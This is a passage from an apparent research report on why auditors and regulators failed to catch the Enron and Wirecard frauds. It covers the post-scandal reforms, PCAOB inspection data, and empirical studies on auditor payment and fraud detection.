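Staffing received the top grade even though the teams were small. FREP's examiners of the 2018 half-year accounts had about 24 years of professional experience on average. ESMA doubted that the teams' delays had changed the outcome, and instead blamed FREP's lack of scepticism towards what Wirecard told it. It also faulted both bodies for waiting until October 2019 to examine the third-party business, although the press had been questioning it since March.

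The grades for 2019 and 2020 seem generous, given how slow the examination was. FREP told BaFin only in May 2020 that it planned a provisional finding of error, and EY discovered the false confirmations before FREP issued that finding. ESMA was judging whether the two bodies had followed reasonable procedures within their powers, and it considered those powers part of the problem.

The rule on "substantial doubts" was close to circular. BaFin could take over the file only if it had such doubts about FREP's work, but it needed detailed information to judge that work, and FREP gave it only general progress reports. Confidentiality rules added to the problem, because the overseer of auditors could not tell BaFin or FREP if it concluded that an auditor had broken the rules.

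Each body told ESMA that it had no power to carry out or order a forensic examination for fraud. By November 2020 they had worked together for 15 years, but they still disagreed about each other's powers, and ESMA recommended that they clear up their misunderstandings. Both had a legal duty to report suspected accounting crimes to prosecutors, who could search offices and seize documents. But both thought they needed strong evidence before making a report, and ESMA doubted that they had the power to collect it, for example by demanding information from auditors. ESMA did not check whether the two bodies had interpreted German law correctly.

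Maijoor warned against drawing general conclusions from one case, though he thought Wirecard had to some extent "stress-tested" the German system. A review of one major failure can't show how many ordinary errors the two tiers corrected.

### Which power could have exposed the missing cash

EY could have exposed the fraud most easily, by writing to the bank in Singapore. Among the public bodies, FREP came closest to exposing it. The trust accounts were on its list of topics from the end of October 2019, seven and a half months before the collapse. But FREP was to examine whether Wirecard had correctly classified the money as cash, which assumes that the money existed. FREP could have asked only Wirecard for proof, and Wirecard might have sent a forged letter like the one EY received the following spring.

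BaFin could have asked Singapore's supervisor whether the trust accounts existed, without relying on the company. Supervisors regularly obtain bank records abroad through their foreign counterparts, and BaFin knew the procedure well because the American SEC had used it to get customers' account records from Wirecard Bank in 2013 and again in May 2019. The system for checking accounts gave BaFin no legal basis for such a request while FREP was in charge. But false accounts also mislead the market, and BaFin had its own powers to investigate market manipulation. It used those powers against short sellers in February 2019 and opened an investigation into Wirecard's statements on 29 April 2020.

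A request to Singapore that spring might have taken months, and the authorities there could have refused it. Even so, an answer by the end of 2019 would have come half a year before the insolvency. New powers alone would not have led to that request. On 14 May 2020, more than two weeks after KPMG reported that it could not trace the money, BaFin still saw no reason to take the examination away from FREP.

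## What the reforms changed, and whether they worked

Congress passed its main reform law after Enron about eight months after the company's bankruptcy, and Germany's parliament passed its law in response to Wirecard eleven months after the insolvency. Both laws gave auditors and supervisors more power and removed some of their conflicts of interest, but companies still pay their own auditors. It is hard to tell whether the laws made a large fraud less likely, because the best American figures come from an overseer that may have become more lenient, and Germany's new system has been running only since 2022.

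### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In *The Enron Collapse*, a briefing for Congress, Jickling (2003) wrote that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 might be the most far-reaching change to American securities law since the 1930s. Most of the Act's main provisions address something that went wrong at Enron.

| Failure at Enron | What the Act changed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit firms reviewed each other, and no independent body inspected Andersen | Created the PCAOB, which inspects the largest firms every year and other auditors of listed companies at least every three years | The SEC controls the PCAOB's membership and budget |
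| Andersen ran much of Enron's internal audit and advised on deals it later audited | Banned auditors from doing internal audit, bookkeeping and several other jobs for audit clients | Auditors may still sell tax advice if the board approves |
| Enron's accounting managers complained about Carl Bass, and Andersen took him off Enron matters | Made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and dismissing the auditor | The company still pays |
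| David Duncan built his career on one client | Made the lead partner hand over after five years | The firm can keep the client indefinitely |
| The SEC left Enron's last three annual reports unread | Required the SEC to review every listed company at least once every three years | A review is still only a reading of what the company files |
| Sherron Watkins's warning stayed inside the company | Protected employees who report fraud from retaliation, and made audit committees accept anonymous complaints | The company still decides who investigates |

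The ban on internal audit work addresses the Enron case most directly, because Andersen could not have been both Enron's internal and external auditor under the new law. Andersen might still have helped with the Raptors, since a company may ask its auditor how to account for a planned deal.

The three-year rule alone would not have been enough, since Enron was not due for another review until 2002. But the Act also requires the SEC to consider a company's size and the swings in its share price when scheduling reviews, which would have given Enron high priority. Jickling reports that Congress authorized $776 million for the SEC for fiscal 2003, $307 million more than the administration had requested.

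Top managers must now personally certify their company's accounts, which makes it harder for a chief executive to claim that he left the numbers to the accountants.

The Act also required the SEC to write rules on analysts' conflicts of interest. In December 2002 a group of investment banks agreed to separate their analysts from their bankers and to pay fines of about $1 billion. Congress gave the SEC power to register and inspect rating agencies only in 2006, too late to prevent the top grades they gave to mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then ended the exemption in Regulation FD that had let rating agencies receive company news before it was public. It also required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, but most borrowers still pay for their own ratings.

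### What the PCAOB's inspections have found

PCAOB inspectors open the files of selected audits and check whether the firm had enough evidence for the opinion it signed. If it didn't, they count the audit as deficient. A deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its inspection report on Deloitte. But an audit that accepted a trustee's letter as evidence of a billion euros in cash, as EY's did at Wirecard, would very likely be found deficient.

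Deficiency rates at the four largest firms fell slowly through the 2010s and then rose sharply, according to a CPA Journal article on fifteen years of inspections, cited in Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*. Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* puts their combined rate at 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022. Ho and Flook (2026) give figures for the years since in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

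| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Four largest combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms do much worse. For firms that don't belong to a global network and are inspected only every three years, the PCAOB expected a deficiency rate of 61% for 2024. Inspectors choose audits mostly by risk, so these figures don't measure the share of all audits that were deficient. If inspectors choose easier audits one year, the rate will drop even if the auditors haven't improved.

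EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its improvement. George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that better auditing explains the whole drop. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates odds of 1 in 14,000 that chance alone would take the four firms from 20% to 8%. If earlier trends had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%.

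Kramer also found the dates of the 2026 reports odd. They were spread over nine weeks, whereas the reports on all four firms carried the same date in 2025, and the report on EY, which had improved most, came last. A firm can ask the PCAOB, and then the SEC, to remove findings before a report appears, and Kramer suspects that at least one firm did this successfully. The PCAOB's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for EY, and neither agency has said whether the three stayed out of decisions about the firm.

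Kramer admits that this is speculation. His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient, or inspectors chose different audits to review. PwC's rate also fell suddenly years before the present board took office, from 30% in 2019 to 1.9% in 2020, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB 2021 inspection reports*.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because the law keeps the firms' objections and the PCAOB's replies secret. The law also stops the PCAOB from publishing criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes them within 12 months, according to the PCAOB's report on KPMG (2026). This gives firms a good reason to fix problems quickly, but a company choosing an auditor may never hear about them. Audit committees can ask their own auditor what the draft report contained, since the firm is free to tell them.

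Inspections probably do improve audits, because a partner who expects an inspector to read the file has a reason to collect better evidence. But the combined rate rose from 12% to 26% and then fell to 8% in five years, which makes it a poor measure of how much good the PCAOB does.

### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB, and the cuts

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate took the provision out. The SEC appoints and removes the PCAOB's board members and approves its standards and budget, as Ho explains in *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts*. After the Senate removed the provision, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, forced out Erica Williams, who had led the PCAOB since 2022, and the SEC replaced all but one of the board's members.

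The PCAOB's budget fell by 9.4% in 2026, and the SEC cut the chairman's pay by 52% and other board members' pay by 42%, CFO Dive reported. *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the workforce was also to shrink. The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That is about an eighth less than in 2025.

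The changes in method may matter more than the money. Corso (2026) reports in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* that in June 2026 the PCAOB proposed to drop a requirement, adopted in 2024, that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. In July, the Financial Times reported signs that the PCAOB would move from checking individual audits towards checking firm-wide controls (*US regulator’s change of tack comes with risk of obscuring audit flaws*, 2026). There is a case for this, because inspectors can prevent many bad audits by fixing one bad control. But the findings on individual audits are public, while those on quality controls usually stay secret. Investors would therefore see less of what the inspectors found, just as the largest firms no longer had to hire an outside evaluator.

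Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. In its strategy to 2030, the PCAOB promises to detect poor audits faster and be more open about inspections, and it directs enforcement at misconduct that has caused demonstrable financial damage. That enforcement priority would have worked badly at Enron, where Andersen's first mistakes on Chewco caused investors no visible losses for four years.

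The board has retreated in some areas, but not in its oversight of brokerage auditors. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the board's inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, and that its chairman wants a permanent inspection program for those auditors by early 2027.

The SEC itself has been less active. It brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down from 456 a year earlier and the fewest since 1991, according to The Straits Times' *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026). Atkins argues that the number of cases is a poor measure of how well the SEC protects investors. He has a point, since a trivial case counts as much as one like Enron. Democrats take control of Congress in 2027 and have promised to scrutinise the slowdown, so enforcement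 could pick up again.

### Germany's law of 2021

Germany's Act to Strengthen Financial Market Integrity, known as the FISG, took effect in stages from July 2021.

| Failure at Wirecard | What the FISG changed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| FREP examined accounts first, and only with the company's consent | BaFin alone has examined accounts since January 2022 and can compel companies to take part | Most of FREP's staff moved to BaFin |
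| FREP could not compel anyone to give it evidence | With concrete signs of a breach, BaFin can demand information from anyone; for significant breaches it can also search offices and seize documents | Banks abroad lie outside its reach |
| Investors heard about the short-selling ban but not about the examination | BaFin may announce that it is examining a company | It must still decide when to do so |
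| EY audited Wirecard for about ten years | Listed companies must change audit firms after ten years, without the extensions Germany used to allow | Ten years is a long time |
| EY also investigated Wirecard for the company | Auditors can no longer sell listed audit clients certain tax and valuation services | An investigation like Project Ring may still be possible |
| Careless auditors risked little | The liability limit for an audit of a listed company rose from €4 million to €16 million, with no limit for gross negligence | The limit concerns claims by the company, not by investors |
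| BaFin employees traded Wirecard shares | BaFin employees may no longer trade most shares and bonds, or derivatives on them | They may still buy investment funds |

BaFin's new right to question auditors is the reform that would have helped most in 2019. BaFin could have asked EY what evidence it had for the trust accounts and learned that no bank had confirmed them. BaFin can use its strongest powers only when it has concrete signs of a breach, but by its own standard it had them from February 2019. It would still have needed help from Singapore to get the bank's own records.

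The higher liability limits help a company, or its insolvency administrator, recover money from a careless auditor. The limits do little for Wirecard's shareholders, who generally have to prove that EY harmed them intentionally. The €16 million limit is small next to the €1.9 billion that EY failed to check properly, although proof of gross negligence removes it.

BaFin also set up teams to study unusually complex or innovative business models and a task force for on-the-spot investigations. BaFin's *After Wirecard* (2021) calls forensic audits "uncharted territory". The ban on share dealing had to be broad because more than 85% of BaFin's employees had access to inside information.

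### Has BaFin improved?

The European markets regulator ESMA reassessed BaFin in July 2024. In the summary of its *Follow-up Report to the fast-track peer review* (2024), reproduced by Insight EU Monitoring (2024), ESMA praised the end of the two-tier system, the better selection of accounts to examine and BaFin's wider powers. It found that BaFin now fully complies with the guidelines it had fallen short of in 2020.

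According to Vixio's *EU Financial Supervisor Satisfied With Germany's Post-Wirecard Progress* (2024), BaFin still lacked full authority to audit what its employees own, and ESMA thought some areas of BaFin's work were still vulnerable to influence. Börsen-Zeitung's *Grounds for a gentle rebuke* noted how quietly ESMA made these criticisms and suggested that ESMA, which had approved the short-selling ban, also wanted to save face, having come under pressure itself over Wirecard.

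ESMA assessed BaFin's rules and procedures, which is easier than assessing whether BaFin would catch another Wirecard. ESMA wrote that the new framework "seems to address" its recommendations but still had to be "fully and effectively implemented". Moving to BaFin, which can search offices, won't necessarily make staff who were too trusting at FREP more sceptical.

BaFin has since shown that it will publicly contradict a listed company. Its *Financial reporting enforcement* (2025) lists several errors it found in the 2019 accounts of the property company ADLER Real Estate. BaFin ruled that ADLER had wrongly valued a building project in Düsseldorf at €375 million and wrongly included another company, ADO Properties, in its consolidated accounts. This is encouraging, but the Düsseldorf dispute was about the value of a site that existed. Discovering that reported cash doesn't exist takes evidence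 from outside the company, and the ADLER case does not show how BaFin would get it.

### Why earlier reforms did not stop Wirecard

Germany and the European Union both responded to Enron with reforms. One of Germany's was the two-tier system that later served Wirecard's investors so badly. Parliament created it in December 2004 so that someone other than the auditor would check listed companies' accounts. In 2006 the EU required its members to put auditors under public oversight and made lead audit partners rotate. After the financial crisis it also limited how long an audit firm could keep a client and what else it could sell to that client.

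The CFA Institute, a body for investment professionals, argues in its comment *Wirecard Scandal Spurs European Commission Consult to Enhance the Quality and Reliability* that auditors' biggest conflict of interest is being paid by the companies they audit. These laws left that arrangement in place, and the institute argues that neither rotating auditors nor limiting their other services addresses the conflict. If companies continue to pay their auditors, it wants stronger checks, including a single European overseer of auditors and a requirement that managers certify their companies' financial controls, as in the United States.

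How auditors are paid is probably only part of the answer. The reforms after Enron concentrated on the auditor's independence, which had been Andersen's weak point. At Wirecard the more direct problem was the quality of the evidence. EY could have met every rule on fees and rotation and still accepted a trustee's letter instead of asking the bank.

The limit on how long a firm could keep a client would also have come too late. If EY's first audit covered the 2009 accounts, a strict ten-year limit would have let it sign the accounts through 2018. A new firm would have started with the 2019 accounts, which EY refused to certify anyway. A fraud that starts at a random point in an auditor's ten-year term will run for an average of five years before a new firm arrives. Partner rotation comes sooner, but the new partner inherits the old files and habits.

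Germany's oversight bodies had new duties but not enough power or curiosity to carry them out. FREP depended on the company's cooperation, and BaFin depended on FREP. APAS oversaw the auditors, but its head faced an inquiry in December 2020 over trades in Wirecard shares, according to a Financial Times headline that the CFA Institute lists.

The German system itself had also drawn a warning in 2017, when ESMA reviewed how seven member states enforced the accounting rules. ESMA found good points in the German model but also areas for improvement. The review covered staffing, how supervisors chose accounts to examine, and how they examined them. FREP later fell short on the last two at Wirecard. ESMA could recommend changes at the time but could not impose them, and Germany kept the two-tier system until after Wirecard collapsed.

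## Evidence on who pays the auditor and who finds fraud

The reforms after Enron and Wirecard left companies paying their own auditors. Those two cases can't show whether another arrangement would have worked better or how often outside checks succeed. The best evidence on who pays the auditor comes from a randomised trial in India. Two studies of large American companies estimate who exposes fraud and how much of it stays hidden.

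### A trial that changed who pays

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the regulator. An audit firm could keep a client for at most three years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

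A plant could buy an audit report for as little as $200. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which means many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants. Roughly half stayed in the old system, and the other half got a package of changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
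2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings again, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure attracts little attention, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

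Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system reported readings within the limit about 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. In the reformed group the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution for the plants in the reformed group, so the improvement didn't come from picking more honest auditors.

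Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, since the same plants had long records of violations.

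### Which part of the package worked

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Every plant in the reformed group got the random assignment, the central pool and the repeat measurements together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately.

The accuracy bonus and the repeat measurements may each have had an effect of their own. When the bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported for the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. Audit firms that had recently had a client rechecked also reported more accurately at plants in the old system. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

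Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee but no risk of a recheck could keep the money and go on inventing readings. Rechecks alone would do little if plants could still choose their auditor, since a reputation for leniency would bring in business.

Having a central fund, rather than the audited company, pay the auditor would copy only one part of the Gujarat package. The PCAOB's compulsory fee pays for inspecting auditors, not for audits. Its inspectors also work from the auditor's files, whereas the engineers in Gujarat returned to the chimney and measured again. The equivalent at Wirecard would have been a second firm writing to the bank in Singapore.

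The costs seem manageable, at least for factories. The researchers tentatively estimate them at about $1,300 per plant, compared with $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution.

### Non-audit fees and other evidence on payment

No comparable trial exists for company accounts. In the Enron period, researchers instead used fee figures disclosed under the SEC's November 2000 rule to look at whether auditors were more lenient with clients that bought a lot of consulting from them.

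Studies of non-audit fees reached conflicting results. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson reported that companies with relatively high non-audit fees were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts, a common sign of managed earnings. The same year, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied companies in financial distress and found no link between non-audit fees and the auditor's willingness to warn that a client might not survive.

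Both results could be right. An auditor might let a client adjust its profit by a cent a share but still refuse to stay silent about a likely bankruptcy, because silence would expose it to lawsuits. Fees alone are also weak evidence of cause. A company going through a merger, for example, may buy more advice and have messier accounts even if its auditor is honest.

Credit ratings provide a closer comparison, because some agencies charge borrowers and others charge investors. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake. That is consistent with payment influencing judgment, but again nobody assigned the agencies at random.

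### Who exposed large American frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first brought each large fraud to light. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept those against companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed cases that judges had dismissed, that had settled for less than $3 million or that looked frivolous for other reasons. This left 216 cases, including Enron, and they read about 800 news articles on each.

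According to Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the companies' own governance uncovered 64 of the frauds, and others, including employees, uncovered 152. The percentages below add up to 100% without the first 64 cases, so they seem to refer to the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Sometimes a large reward; often their job |
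| Short sellers | 15% | A profit if the share price fell |
| Analysts | 14% | Less risk of demotion, but no better chance of promotion |
| Media | 13% | A better job for the journalist |
| Industry regulators | 13% | They came across fraud in their normal work |
| Auditors | 10% | A higher risk of losing the client |
| SEC | 7% | It had a legal duty to police the market |
| Clients or competitors | 5% | |
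| Shareholders | 3% | The value of their shares |
| Law firms | 3% | Fees from lawsuits |

On that reading, the SEC exposed about 11 of the 216 frauds and auditors about 15. An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), credited auditors with 14% of cases and employees with 19%, so different figures circulate. In both versions, auditors and the SEC together exposed only about a fifth of the cases.

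Journalists did better in the biggest cases. When Dyck and colleagues weighted each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed, the media's share of detections rose from 13% to 24%. A reporter gains little from exposing a small irregularity at an unknown company but can build a career on a case like Enron. By contrast, auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who didn't, and the study found no significant evidence that they gained other clients in return.

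Employees often have the information needed to expose fraud, but reporting it can seriously harm their careers. Of the employee whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under American law, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers, and successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after adjusting for other differences between industries, although healthcare workers may also find fraud easier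 to spot.

Deciding who came first requires judgment. The researchers credited the Enron case to Jonathan Weil's article in the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins. That is reasonable if the aim is to find who started the process, but the bankruptcy came more than a year later, after work by many other people. An employee may also have secretly tipped off a journalist, in which case the method gives employees too little credit.

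After Enron and WorldCom, a telephone company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2002, auditors' share of the frauds uncovered rose from 6% to 24%, and the SEC's from 5% to 10%. Dyck and colleagues link the auditors' improvement to a new standard of October 2002 that gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Part of the increase may have been temporary, since Andersen's former clients had just hired new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. The researchers found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for whistleblowers had any effect.

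### How much fraud stays hidden

Andersen's collapse also gave the same three economists a way to estimate how many frauds nobody finds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, start from a simple relation:

share of companies committing fraud = share caught committing fraud ÷ share of frauds that get caught

Researchers can count the companies caught committing fraud, but they can't directly count those whose fraud is never found. After Enron, however, Andersen's former clients all came under unusually close scrutiny from new auditors, journalists and short sellers. If that scrutiny exposed nearly all the fraud at those companies, the amount found there indicates how much fraud exists in total, including what normally goes undetected.

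The method relies on two assumptions:

- before the collapse, Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other companies
- after it, all the fraud at Andersen's former clients came to light

If both hold, dividing the rate of exposed fraud at other companies by the rate at Andersen's former clients gives the share of frauds that get caught in normal times. The study compared 353 large former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The counts for each group below follow from the published totals and ratios.

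| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Estimated share caught in normal times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Restated accounts, without clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

For restated accounts, 4.9% divided by 14.4% is 0.34, so the usual checks apparently caught about a third of the problems. Dyck and colleagues trust the first two rows most because new auditors are good at finding accounting problems but are unlikely to uncover something like a secret price-fixing deal. Combining those rows gives a best estimate of 33% for the share caught, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

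In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.39% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. If 33.2% of frauds are detected, the share committing fraud, detected or not, was about 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%. This estimate depends on the detection rate, and using the 47% rate from the lawsuits themselves lowers it to 7%. An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), estimated that only a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven companies was committing fraud.

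If the second assumption is wrong, fraud is more common than estimated. For example, if the extra scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud at Andersen's former clients, the share caught in normal times would be about 27% (0.33 × 0.8), and nearly 13% of companies would be committing fraud. The researchers therefore call 10% a lower bound.

The estimate is a lower bound only if the first assumption holds. If Andersen's clients had committed fraud one and a half times as often as other companies, normal checks would have caught about half of all frauds, and the share of fraudulent companies would be just under 7%. The researchers tested this with eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Four of the measures count only misconduct that later came to light, so they could miss fraud that a lenient auditor had helped to hide. The other four are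 based on suspicious patterns in the accounts, so they are more convincing here. The researchers repeated the original comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

The 10% estimate is therefore plausible but uncertain, and the row for frauds exposed by auditors contains only 21 cases. All of the lawsuits ended without a verdict, so they concern alleged fraud. Even so, 10% is at the low end of the estimates other researchers reached by different methods. In one survey, finance chiefs said that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance.

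Dyck and colleagues also estimate that fraud cost shareholders $254 billion in 2004 and that complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cost companies $19.9 billion a year. They calculate that the Act would pay for itself if it reduced the share of fraudulent companies from 10% to 9%, but they do not test whether it did.

### The frauds that never happen

All of these figures leave out the fraud that audits prevent. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, all the managers would falsify the accounts if nobody checked them. Audits deter 70 of the companies, and auditors make another 15 correct their figures before publication. The remaining 15 publish false accounts, and five of them are caught. The public sees five scandals, all at companies whose accounts the auditor had approved, even though audits prevented 85 of the 100 frauds.

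The numbers are invented, and the true rate of prevention could be much lower, but they show why a collection of scandals makes auditors look worse than they are. The list of who exposed the 216 American frauds has the same bias, because when an auditor quietly forces a correction, there is no lawsuit to count. The study of Andersen's former clients is designed to exclude deterrence, since it covers only misconduct that had begun before anyone could foresee the extra scrutiny.

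The Gujarat trial did measure deterrence, because the researchers tested pollution at plants in both groups whether or not anybody had caught them. That is much harder with company accounts, because an engineer can measure a chimney again in a day, while a second auditor would need months to learn a large company's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors might therefore need assignments of several years. They also point out that a few large audit firms have more reputation to lose than the many small ones in Gujarat, though they doubt reputation is enough without a regulator.

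The American results may not carry over to other countries either. In University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck speculated that about as much fraud goes undetected in Canada, but he had studied only American companies. The count of who exposed fraud relies on American lawyers suing after almost every sharp fall in a large company's share price. In a country where such lawsuits are rarer, the same method would find fewer frauds even if companies there were no more honest.

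## Why the outside checks failed at the same time

The closest thing to a shared cause of the failures at Enron and Wirecard is that the other official checkers mostly accepted the auditor's opinion without question, so one bad audit weakened several checks at once. No single weakness explains all the failures, however. Fees help explain why the auditors and the banks' analysts failed but not why the public supervisors did, and gaps in the law mattered much more in Germany than in the United States.

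With only two cases, it is easy to find the cause one was looking for. In *Understanding Enron*, the law professor Coffee (2002) compared Enron's failure to a Rorschach test, an inkblot in which people see what is already on their minds. One way to guard against this is to ask which checkers' failures an explanation can't account for.

| Explanation | Where it fits at Enron | Where it fits at Wirecard | What it can't explain |
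|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by the company | Andersen's Houston office; the banks' analysts | EY, in part | The SEC and BaFin |
| Reliance on another checker's approval | The SEC, rating agencies and directors | BaFin, which relied on FREP | Andersen and EY, which had to form their own opinions |
| Dependence on managers for information | The rating agencies | EY and FREP | Andersen's approval of the Raptors, which it helped to design |
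| Gaps in legal responsibility | A side issue at the SEC | BaFin, FREP and the money laundering authorities | Andersen and EY, whose duties were clear |
| Deference to an admired company | Analysts and directors | BaFin | Andersen's partners, who debated dropping Enron |
| Distrust of critics | Very little | BaFin and the Munich prosecutors | The SEC; EY's reliance on the trustee |
| Lack of skill or staff | The SEC | FREP, in part | Andersen and EY |

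### Fees and information

Fee dependence cannot explain BaFin's failure, because the firms it supervises pay levies but can't replace it with a milder supervisor. FREP found no error in Wirecard's 2014 accounts, although ESMA saw evidence that it was independent of both Wirecard and EY. KPMG worked for Wirecard, yet it reported that it could not tell whether the revenue existed. It had a narrow task and no earlier opinions of its own to defend, which may matter as much as who pays.

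Managers supplied much of the checkers' information. Ronald Barone of S&P defended this to the Senate, arguing that managers had an interest in telling the agency the truth because a false picture would eventually hurt the company's credibility. Senator Fred Thompson called this "a chicken-and-egg deal", since managers might prefer to play down bad news. Barone's argument holds for managers who expect their company to be sound in five years, but not for those who are already hiding losses and would lose more by admitting them now than by risking discovery later.

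Poor access to information explains less of the rating agencies' failure at Enron than the agencies claimed. Glenn Reynolds, who ran the independent credit research firm CreditSights, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that he could hardly recall a case in which the agencies had so much leverage to get information and achieved so little with it. The short seller James Chanos judged Enron better without that leverage. At Wirecard, dependence on the company for information was a more serious handicap, though EY could still have written to the bank.

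### Legal gaps, admiration and distrust

BaFin could take over FREP's examination of Wirecard's accounts only under narrow conditions, and for months no authority accepted responsibility for supervising Wirecard AG under the money laundering rules. The nearest equivalent at Enron was the wind farm application that the SEC and the energy regulator each considered the other's responsibility, but it had little to do with the false accounts. The SEC had the legal authority to review Enron's annual reports.

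Both companies were widely admired. According to Donway's *Enron's Collapse at 20*, Enron held the title of most innovative company in the Fortune 500 for its last six years. Nieman Reports' *Looking for Answers in the Enron Story* suggests how such a reputation can keep people from speaking up. Analysts and highly paid directors found it hard to say "I don't get it" about a company they were supposed to understand.

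Deference is hard to prove, though. Coffee (2004), in *What Caused Enron?*, criticises commentators for assuming what they need to prove when they conclude from a rise in scandals that business morality must have declined. Inferring deference from a checker's silence is the same mistake. The other evidence from Enron is mixed. The rating agencies refused the company's requests for a higher rating, and Andersen's partners were worried enough to discuss dropping Enron as a client.

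BaFin fits the explanation better, because it cited Wirecard's importance to the economy as a reason for banning short selling. It didn't impose a ban after the 2016 attack, before Wirecard joined the DAX. But Wirecard's shares were also much less volatile in 2016, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the company's new status made the difference.

Distrust of critics explains much of BaFin's failure but almost none of the SEC's. The SEC had received few substantive complaints about Enron, and the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs found none that seemed relevant to the later allegations. Chanos and the research firm Off Wall Street spoke mainly to investors and analysts. The analysts who heard them found their arguments weak, but didn't treat them as enemies of the market.

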